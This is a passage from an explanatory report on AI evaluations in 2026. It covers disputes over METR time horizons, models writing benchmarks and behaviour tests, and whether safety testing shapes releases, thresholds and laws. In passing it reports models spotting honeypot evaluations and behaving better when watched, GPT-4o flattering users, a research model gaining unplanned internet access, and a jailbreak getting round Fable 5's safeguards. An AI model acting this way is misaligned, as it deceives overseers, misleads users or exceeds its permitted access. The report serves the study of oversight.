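The success rate also depends heavily on whether tasks completed with human help are counted. Over the six months to July, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. EconoTimes reports that the October figures count only tasks that agents finished without help, so they leave out work that an agent completed after a short correction. The November report, *The jagged frontier*, also covers the agents' cost, the number of experiments and how researchers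 spend their time, so OpenAI doesn't treat the success rate alone as a measure of research progress.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks predict. For the same models, the prediction is 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. For the best model available on September 1, the predicted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

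OpenAI's published success rates roughly support the figure of 12 minutes. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two October rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March, when the rates were 23% and 13%, gives 13 minutes and 51 minutes. Over those seven months, the 80% horizon barely grew, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown 3.9-fold. These estimates are rough because each curve rests on two points and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. But they suggest that Naam's claim of very slow progress in real work depends heavily on using the 80% horizon.

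Impossible requests could explain part of this. Most of METR's tasks are known to be possible because people have completed them at least once, but a researcher may ask an agent to make a wrong idea work. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the curve's slope *β* at 1, the impossible requests halve the agent's 80% horizon but reduce its 50% horizon by only a fifth. If a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80%, however short the tasks are. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

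The two sets of human times may also describe people with different levels of familiarity with the work. METR's times come mostly from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on METR's own code. OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take. If it has one of its own researchers in mind, the same task would count as much longer on METR's scale, and dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by 5 to 18 would reduce the gap to about 2 to 7 times. The 5-to-18 range comes from a small number of problems, though, and no correction is needed if OpenAI's estimates also assume a newcomer.

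Naam's predicted horizons are also indirect, because they are converted from scores on Epoch AI's index into hours. The conversion probably overestimates GPT-6 Astra's horizon, since the model's overall score is higher than its software engineering score. But the error may be small. METR's newer tests put the 50% horizon of the best models at about a working week, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, close to the 6.6 hours implied by Naam's ratio of 33. The ratios of 133 and 177 are less reliable, because they compare the companies' results with the best model from any developer.

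Naam is probably right that agents do worse on real research requests than on METR's tasks. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the ratios combine differences in the tasks, in what counts as success and in whose time is estimated. METR has been trying to close the gap from its side, and Naam credits it for this, citing the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

### What a time horizon measures

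Even on METR's own tasks, a time horizon is useful only if the time a person takes is a good guide to how hard the task is for AI. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂ *t*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *α* is the model's ability and *t* is the human time. METR's method makes *f* a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian let it bend. Their curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better on all 12 measures they tried.

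The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes mainly affects six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their estimates moved outside METR's margins of error. For the strongest models, the methods gave almost the same results.

When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability, *α*, on a suitable scale, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's line may therefore be a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth has been exponential.

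Their analysis assumes that METR's tasks are realistic and that its human times are sound. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin disputes both assumptions and concludes that the chart "cannot be saved". METR's tasks usually involve no other people or agents, rarely punish a single mistake and take place in settings that don't change on their own. In METR's original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the half of the tasks that METR rated messiest.

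Witkin also thinks some models had seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the set that supplied most of METR's tasks, have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's study and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public questions.

The human completion times come from a small group of people whom METR recruited mainly through its employees' contacts. On some short tasks, they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's published margins of error don't cover mistakes in these times. Witkin is right about this, and it matters most for claims that a model can do "a five-hour task".

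Witkin's weaker objection is that METR's hourly pay rewarded people for working slowly. The fastest person on each task also earned a bonus equal to full hourly pay for the average time taken. On a three-hour task with three people, an average worker would have about a one in three chance of a bonus worth three hours' pay. Working an hour longer would earn one more hour's pay but could easily lose them the bonus.

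METR didn't comment before Witkin's article came out. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that one of METR's authors has since defended the central findings. METR's original paper had already answered some of the criticism. It argued that even if the times were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that can do days or weeks of work. It also found that models were improving at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner tasks.

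Witkin replies that the errors may differ between tasks. If experts would finish the long tasks much faster but the short ones only slightly faster, the real growth would be slower than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler found a stable doubling time in a reanalysis but didn't test this kind of uneven error.

METR's work in other areas suggests that time horizons vary much more between kinds of task than their growth rates do. Horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, so a model with a five-hour horizon in software might manage only three to eight minutes on visual tasks. But both grew at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year when Ho wrote. At that pace, visual horizons would take five to seven doublings, or around three years, to reach the current software level. A chart that badly overstates what AI can do today may therefore be accurate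 within a few years, but only if horizons keep growing, which makes OpenAI's 80% horizon especially important to watch.

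## Whether AI models can write the evaluations

If AI models could write good evaluations, evaluation could keep up with the other work that AI speeds up. Writing an evaluation involves deciding what to measure, producing tasks, writing graders and checking that the result is sound. Models can already produce tasks and graders in large numbers, but they are much weaker at deciding what is worth measuring, and people still do a lot of the checking.

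How much models help depends on how a team spends its time. Suppose an evaluation takes 100 hours: 20 to decide what to measure, 50 to produce tasks and graders, and 30 to check them. If a model does the production instantly, the team still needs the other 50 hours, so it works only twice as fast. If the team has the model write ten times as many tasks and checks each one as carefully as before, checking alone takes 300 hours.

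### Deciding what to measure

For the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

The ratings did improve, though. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But if METR's staff found no design useful, the bar must be lower than usefulness, since a design can be clear and workable but not worth the time to build.

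METR's staff are also hard to impress, because they design evaluations for a living and have probably thought of the obvious ones. A sensible but familiar idea is no use to them, though it might help a company that has no evaluations. To measure how far the models fall short of people, the same staff would have to judge designs by people such as newly hired researchers, and they might not find many of those useful either.

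Progress in AI models' ability to design evaluations will be hard to track, because an expert has to read each proposal and judge whether it is worth building. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports.

An earlier METR test found a similar weakness. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Yet when METR tested the same model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and said it would need to develop more hard ones. A model good at writing evaluations could have supplied them.

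A model can practice fixing bugs by running tests to check its work, but there is no similar test for whether an evaluation measures the right thing. People may not find out for months whether its scores predict something they care about. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* calls evaluations of hard-to-verify work "notoriously hard" to create. Running them on a large scale requires compromises, such as relying on imperfect model judges or counting how many human-identified points a model also finds. A model also can't always get the criteria by asking people at the start, because they often discover their criteria only by looking at results.

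### Copying an existing benchmark

Writing evaluations should be easier for models if somebody has already decided what to measure. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models build cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (500 Python bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks).

The building model received the benchmark scores and transcripts of seven models, in some cases including itself. It had 16 hours to write roughly 50 original tasks and a grader. It could try its tasks on the seven models, compare the resulting ranking with the real one, and revise the tasks or the grader as often as time allowed. After it submitted its work, the researchers collected fresh answers from the seven models and from three more whose results the builder had never seen. The fresh answers prevented a builder from succeeding by making up answers or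 keeping only convenient ones.

The main measure of quality was pairwise accuracy. Among pairs of models with different scores on the real benchmark, this is the share that the substitute ranked in the same order. Guessing would get about 50% of the pairs right.

| Model that built the substitute | Terminal-Bench, all pairs | Terminal-Bench, pairs with an unseen model | SWE-bench Verified, all pairs | SWE-bench Verified, pairs with an unseen model |
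|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 75% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 42% | 62% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62% | 58% | 40% | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 33% | 43% | 32% |

The ten substitutes averaged 53%, and half of them did worse than guessing. The best one, Claude Opus 4.7's version of Terminal-Bench, put 31 of 45 pairs in the right order. A random ranking of ten models does at least that well about 8% of the time. If all ten substitutes had ranked the models at random, there would have been a slightly better than even chance that at least one did as well as Claude's.

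Some substitute evaluations worked on the models their builder knew but failed on new ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version of SWE-bench Verified correctly ordered 14 of 20 pairs of known models, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included an unseen model.

GLM-5.2's work on the same benchmark suggests how this happens. Its grader combined program tests, a model's verdicts and checks on the structure of the answer. GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting them, and the grader's accuracy on the known models rose from 65% to 75% in one round of revision. On fresh answers collected by the researchers, the version it submitted got 55% of the same pairs right. There were only 20 pairs, so the earlier improvement amounted to two pairs, and GLM-5.2 may have been fitting its grader to chance variation.

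Zhu and colleagues also measured whether the substitutes preserved the score gaps between models. They divided the standard deviation of the models' scores on each substitute by the standard deviation on the real benchmark, so the ideal ratio is 1. The ratio was below 0.5 for six of the ten substitutes. For GPT-5.4's version of Terminal-Bench it was 0.06, so a typical gap of ten points between models shrank to about half a point.

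A small average error can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's version of SWE-bench Verified was off by only 3 points on average, the smallest error of all, but it ranked 43% of the pairs of models correctly. When models' real scores are close together, a test that gives them all about the same score will have a small error but be useless for choosing between them.

The close scores also make the experiment a harder test than it looks. On SWE-bench Verified, three of the 45 pairs of models were exactly tied, and the order of nearly tied models is partly luck, so even a very good substitute might not reproduce it. The builders were also weaker than the best models of late 2026. The two with the strongest reputations for coding, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, generally did best.

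Still, these builders had a lot of help from the real benchmark. It showed which ability mattered, its transcripts showed where models struggled, and its ranking showed whether each revision was an improvement. Someone who wants to test whether models give sound advice to small businesses has no such ranking. If a draft test puts one model ahead of another, that model may give better advice, or the grader may just favor long answers. Models that struggle to copy a benchmark when they have the right ranking are unlikely to do better without it.

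A team that already has the benchmark can save money more simply by running only some of its tasks. Ndzomga's reduced tests ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, although those agents may have differed more in ability. A model that writes evaluations would be most valuable where no benchmark exists, but its work is also hardest to check there.

### Tests of behavior from a description

Evaluations of bad behavior, such as deceiving a user, have been easier to automate because people choose the behavior and models only have to create situations that test for it. Anthropic wants to speed up this work because evaluations take a long time to develop and can become obsolete through contamination or because models become too capable for them. It has released two free tools for this, Petri and Bloom.

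A researcher using Petri describes a situation, such as one where the model under test works for a company and comes across signs of fraud. Another model then simulates the users and tools in a long conversation, and Petri summarizes how the tested model behaved. This helps researchers find kinds of misbehavior they hadn't thought to look for.

Bloom starts from a behavior instead of a situation. If a researcher describes flattery, for example, Bloom generates and runs many scenarios that could bring it out, then estimates how often it occurs and how severe it is. This makes Bloom more suitable for comparing models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviors in 16 models.

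To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues compared its scores with labels they had assigned by hand and found a strong correlation, which Longterm Wiki's *Scalable Eval Approaches* gives as a rank correlation of 0.86. They also ran Bloom on models that were misaligned on purpose, and it reliably distinguished them from ordinary ones. This is like running a bug's tests on the code before and after the fix, since a working test has to give different results. But deliberately misaligned models may misbehave more blatantly than any finished model a developer would encounter.

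A high rank correlation means that Bloom and the researchers put cases in much the same order, not that they agree on how bad each one is. Suppose people rate the severity of four conversations at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a model judge rates them at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation is perfect, but if a score of 5 or more counts as misbehavior, half of the conversations qualify by the people's ratings and none by the judge's. This matters little for comparing two models with the same judge, but a lot for a developer who wants to know how often its model misbehaves.

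Neither check shows that the scenarios are believable, and a model may behave better in a scenario that looks fake. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves, and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a honeypot, a trap that tempts the model to misbehave. A tool that writes hundreds of scenarios can repeat the same giveaway in all of them.

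Evaluators can try to remove signs that a model is being tested. Longterm Wiki reports that version 2.0 of Petri reduced evaluation awareness by 47.3%. With a reduction of that size, a model that had recognized 60% of the tests would still recognize about 32%.

### Generating training environments

Automating this work is most useful for training environments, because a developer needs thousands of them. In the budget for SecProbe, the security benchmark, a model writes tasks for about 64 cents each, whereas most training tasks cost at least $200. This comparison overstates the savings, because the higher price can include an expert's time for checking.

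Models generate tasks best when the source material already contains an answer. The SWE-rebench V2 collection starts from bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the accepted fix and its tests exist before a model is used. A model can also create a task by breaking working code. The project's existing tests confirm that the code is broken, and the original code is a solution.

Having a model write everything from scratch is riskier. FACET tests the grader by running it before and after the reference solution, which catches only mistakes that make the pieces disagree. Suppose the instruction is to delete files more than a week old, but the reference solution and the grader both use a limit of ten days. The task passes the check, but every model that follows the instruction fails.

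Selecting hard tasks makes this problem worse. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tasks, of which 900 are too easy, 50 are hard, and 50 have graders that reject most correct answers. A developer that keeps only the tasks its current model seldom passes will keep 100, half of them broken. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that this can happen even after people have screened the tasks.

Models also need help to use evaluations properly while they train other models. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours and one AI chip to improve a small model, along with written procedures based on the experience of human engineers. The evaluation procedure required the agent to use the benchmark's official program, save the raw outputs, look at 15 random examples and decide whether each main type of failure came from the data, the training or the way the model was run.

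With GPT-5.4 as the agent, 7.6% of evaluation steps failed when it had all the procedures, and 22.8% failed when the researchers removed the evaluation procedure. On one of the small models, the final score fell from 32.6 to 24.0. Most of these failures were probably easy to notice, since a command that doesn't run produces an error message, unlike a grader that accepts bad answers.

### Shared mistakes

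A model that writes or grades a test may miss the failures it shares with the model being tested. If both misread the same kind of diagram, the model writing the test can put the misreading in the answer key, and the test will then mark the mistake right and the correct answer wrong. It may also leave out whole areas of work because it fails to identify them as difficult. Epoch AI also found that models ranked their own output above better work by people, so a model may misgrade similar models even when it can detect their faults.

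There is a mathematical limit on how much such a judge can help. Suppose a model judge grades every answer and people grade a random sample to correct the judge's errors. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of *ρ* with the truth, then, for the same precision, the judge reduces the number of human grades needed by a share of

*ρ*².

Longterm Wiki reports that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that an AI judge can save at most half of the human grading needed to evaluate frontier models.

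A judge saves less human grading when it shares the model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. The judge also gets 100 wrong, and it marks the model wrong wherever their answers differ. If they share no mistakes, the judge marks 200 answers wrong, and half of those marks are its own errors. Then *ρ*² is 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the human grading. If they share 50 mistakes, the judge catches only half of the model's errors, and the saving drops to 20%. If they share all 100, the judge marks everything correct and saves nothing. With no shared mistakes, the saving approaches one half as both error rates fall toward zero.

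The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model it grades. A judge can be more accurate even when the two models are equally able, because judging can be easier than answering. For example, a judge with a reliable answer key or an expert's rubric doesn't need to solve the problem itself. But somebody has to write the key, and if another model writes it, that model may make the same mistakes as the one being graded.

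Using a judge from a different developer should reduce the overlap but won't remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text and often by similar methods. Models can also share a general weakness. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A panel of models that are all weak at this would give a confident but unreliable verdict.

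People make different mistakes from models, so even a small sample of human checks can reveal an error that every model shares. Part of the sample needs to be random, because checking only the cases where two models disagree misses those where both make the same mistake. People also have trouble judging work beyond their own ability. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides. Longterm Wiki cites experiments in which debate led to the right answer 76% to 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to help catch errors, but not to produce an answer key.

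Running a program can show whether it works, such as whether it sorts a list correctly, without relying on a person's or a model's judgment. This is probably why automatic generation of evaluations has gone furthest in coding. But running code checks only part of what makes it good. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and often produced working code that the projects couldn't easily use, partly because the tests the agents wrote didn't cover enough.

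A coding agent that writes tests for its own code is writing a small evaluation. Newer agents write better code than those from early 2025, but an agent that misunderstands what a function should do can still write the same misunderstanding into the test, which will then pass despite the error. Catching the error requires an expected result from another source, such as an older version of the program, a mathematical rule or a person who knows what the function is for.

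## Whether evaluations delay or change releases

If a developer uses a poor test to improve a chatbot, users eventually complain and the developer can fix the problem. Releasing a dangerous model is harder to undo, so many developers have promised to test for dangerous abilities before release. People disagree about how much releases depend on these tests now and how much they should.

Some evaluators think a developer should hold a model back until tests can support a claim that it is safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), METR proposed that developers say in advance which model abilities they can handle safely, and stop if a model exceeds them before protections are adequate. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that rigorous decisions about the most advanced models require more and better evaluations than exist. Together, these positions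 imply that a shortage of good tests should slow releases.

Critics reply that evaluations, and the safeguards tied to them, already take time and make models less useful for little gain. Users of Claude Fable 5 complained that its safeguards were too broad, and the US government still took the model offline in June 2026 over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. A third group thinks evaluations rarely change what companies do, which would mean they don't delay releases much.

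### How a capability threshold works

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in an earlier METR comparison used capability thresholds, which covered abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research.

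When a developer sets a threshold, it names an ability and commits to certain steps if a model has it, such as blocking some requests, guarding the model against theft or halting its development. Evaluations then have to show whether the model has the ability. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a two-stage process in which developers first assess what a model can do, then assess whether their safeguards are good enough.

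Developers can't safely test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon by having a person build one, so they test the model for easier abilities that the person would need along the way. If the model clearly lacks one of these, the developer can rule out the dangerous ability. If the model has them all, the test can't rule out the dangerous ability, but it doesn't confirm it either.

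A model that fails all 20 tasks in a test could still have a true pass rate as high as 14% on similar tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failed tasks in a row.

Developers also need a margin, because models improve between tests. Suppose a developer wants to act before its models can do research projects that take a person *c* hours. If time horizons double every *d* months and the next test is *g* months away, the warning has to come when the horizon reaches

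*c* × 2^(−*g*/*d*).

Some developers set an early-warning threshold below the level that worries them, *c*, because capabilities could reach *c* before the next test. If *c* is 160 hours and the doubling time is 3.6 months, as METR recently measured, the warning should come at 90 hours when the next test is three months away and at 50 hours when it is six months away.

### When a test can no longer rule a danger out

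As models improve, more of them pass the easier tests, so the results become less informative. Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous ability. If 95% of those models pass an old test, but so do 80% of the harmless ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 12%. A developer that held back every model that passed would hold back 80% of the harmless ones.

The developer can write a harder test, but that may take months. It can also look for other kinds of evidence, or assume that the model is dangerous and add safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it added stricter safeguards.

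This avoids waiting for a better test, but it depends on the protections working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, though the rating stayed at "low" or below.

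Adding safeguards is harder when the danger is that AI will speed up AI research. A developer can have its model refuse a stranger's questions about viruses, but it wants its own staff to use the model for AI research. Anthropic turned to other evidence when its tests of a model's ability to do this research stopped working.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains why the survey was weak evidence.

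The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. It also thought that following up only with people whose answers implied more danger risked biasing the results, since they might feel pressure to lower their estimates. The survey's wording also favored lower estimates, because its key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

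METR also had an objection that better survey questions wouldn't resolve. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, but AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. For example, models might do all the programming, run every experiment and analyze the results while people only chose the direction.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but relied on other evidence. People had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a field of research. METR also had its own test results. This reasoning was good enough for a review in May, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public use to draw on.

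The next review covered models that Anthropic had as of July 15. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic had estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of just under two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy seemed to have been crossed.

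No existing test could have settled a question this close. METR separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a margin of error from about 1.3 to 3 times. When a threshold falls well inside the margin of error, the decision depends on the burden of proof. A developer that has to show it is below the threshold would have to act, while one that can wait for proof that it has crossed the threshold could continue.

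The consequences of crossing the threshold were also mild. In February, Anthropic had said it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause that same month. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found similar weaknesses across the industry. Companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

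### From six months to ten days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) that testers had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. For o3, two years later, some testers had less than a week. People involved also told the newspaper that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the final ones.

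Both sides may have been right. Automation makes known tests faster to run, but it doesn't help much with finding dangers nobody has thought to test for. The dangers that took two months to find in GPT-4 were probably of this kind.

Outside testers still work quickly. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, for 10 business days, which was enough time for only a few tests of its own. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

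A developer may release a model before evaluators reach a firm conclusion about it. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9, METR's hardest tasks had not established an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, evaluations and information.

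Ten business days of testing take two calendar weeks. By Berjikly's count, the three leading labs together put out a major release about every 15 days in 2026, so each lab averages one roughly every 45 days. If nothing else happened during testing, those two weeks would take up nearly a third of the time between a lab's releases. But a developer can also write documentation, prepare its servers and run other tests during that time, so the delay is probably shorter than two weeks.

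More thorough work takes longer. METR began its review of the February risk report on March 6 and shared the final versions with Anthropic more than seven weeks later, on April 27. Its assessment of Anthropic's research speed took 11 weeks. METR's finding about the July 15 models came out 113 days later, on November 5. That is slightly longer than the doubling time for time horizons in METR's recent tests.

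### Internal use before release

Staff at the developer use a model before its release, and a model that could speed up AI research would do so there. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report described an internal model that outscored Anthropic's released models. If employees get a model two months before the public does, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, the best internal model can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as the best public one can.

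Developers seldom publish the dates on which internal use began, so outsiders can't calculate the usual gap between internal use and release. For GPT-4, the gap was at most seven months, the time between the end of its training and its release, but that was long before developers released models at their current pace.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* recommends that outsiders assess the risks of internal use at regular intervals across the industry. These reviews would cover models that developers never release, and they wouldn't delay any particular launch. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026).

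### What companies did with the results

The broadest evidence on whether outside evaluations matter comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

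Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could amount to a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of the 179, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

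Governments did little more. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% counts findings with no documented response, so it probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company may fix a problem without crediting the outsiders who found it, especially if its own staff found it too. If companies acted on a third of these 154 findings without documenting it, the share with a response would rise from 14% to 43%. The study also leaves out companies' internal tests, which happen earlier and probably influence releases more.

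Casper and colleagues compare AI with food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, where oversight bodies have formal ways to demand a response and check that they get one. A similar rule for AI would show how many of the 154 findings the companies ignored and how many they dealt with privately.

Testing can delay a release. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, saying that the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI released it in early August. The company had more reason than usual to wait, because a developer can't take back a model once people have copied it.

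In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its automated evaluations had looked good and that it had no release test for flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because it trusted the scores and the reactions of a small group of users.

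Dangerous abilities can also limit who gets a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets Anthropic sell a model with dangerous abilities without waiting for proof that it is harmless.

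OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. This was the company's longest recent stoppage, and it followed an incident rather than a test score.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 is the clearest case of a leading model going offline over a test result, but the result didn't come from Anthropic's pre-release tests. On June 12, three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by turning off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

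The government's letter didn't give details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. The company watched a demonstration of the method, which found a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic called the action disproportionate.

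Before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Narrower jailbreaks could still have existed, and Anthropic said it suspected that no model could yet resist every attempt. The company and the government had apparently never agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a withdrawal.

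The government lifted its controls on June 30, and users began regaining access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). It also added a classifier to block attempts to exploit the model (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

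In this case, a demonstration led to a new safeguard within three weeks, so evaluations can change what a company does when a government enforces the result. But if Anthropic described the flaws correctly, its customers lost access to the models for 18 days over abilities people could get elsewhere.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose their evidence so that the government can check it.

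Existing evaluations are good enough for a law like this, because it requires developers to report their tests but doesn't set a score that a model must reach. Disclosure can also expose a poor test. METR could criticize Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had published its conclusion and shared the questions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, since officials can't otherwise verify a company's claims.

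New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Developers can report an incident without having a test that can predict one, so the reporting duty doesn't depend on the quality of evaluations.

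Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Checking whether a company followed its own framework is much easier than checking whether its model is safe. But if the framework has no numerical thresholds, an auditor has little to check the company's conduct against.

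Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice make a stronger commitment, agreeing to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable and to leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their evaluations. The strongest models would need a very wide margin for automated research, because METR's tasks couldn't set an upper limit on their abilities there. A signatory could still justify a release with evidence about its safeguards.

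### Bills before Congress

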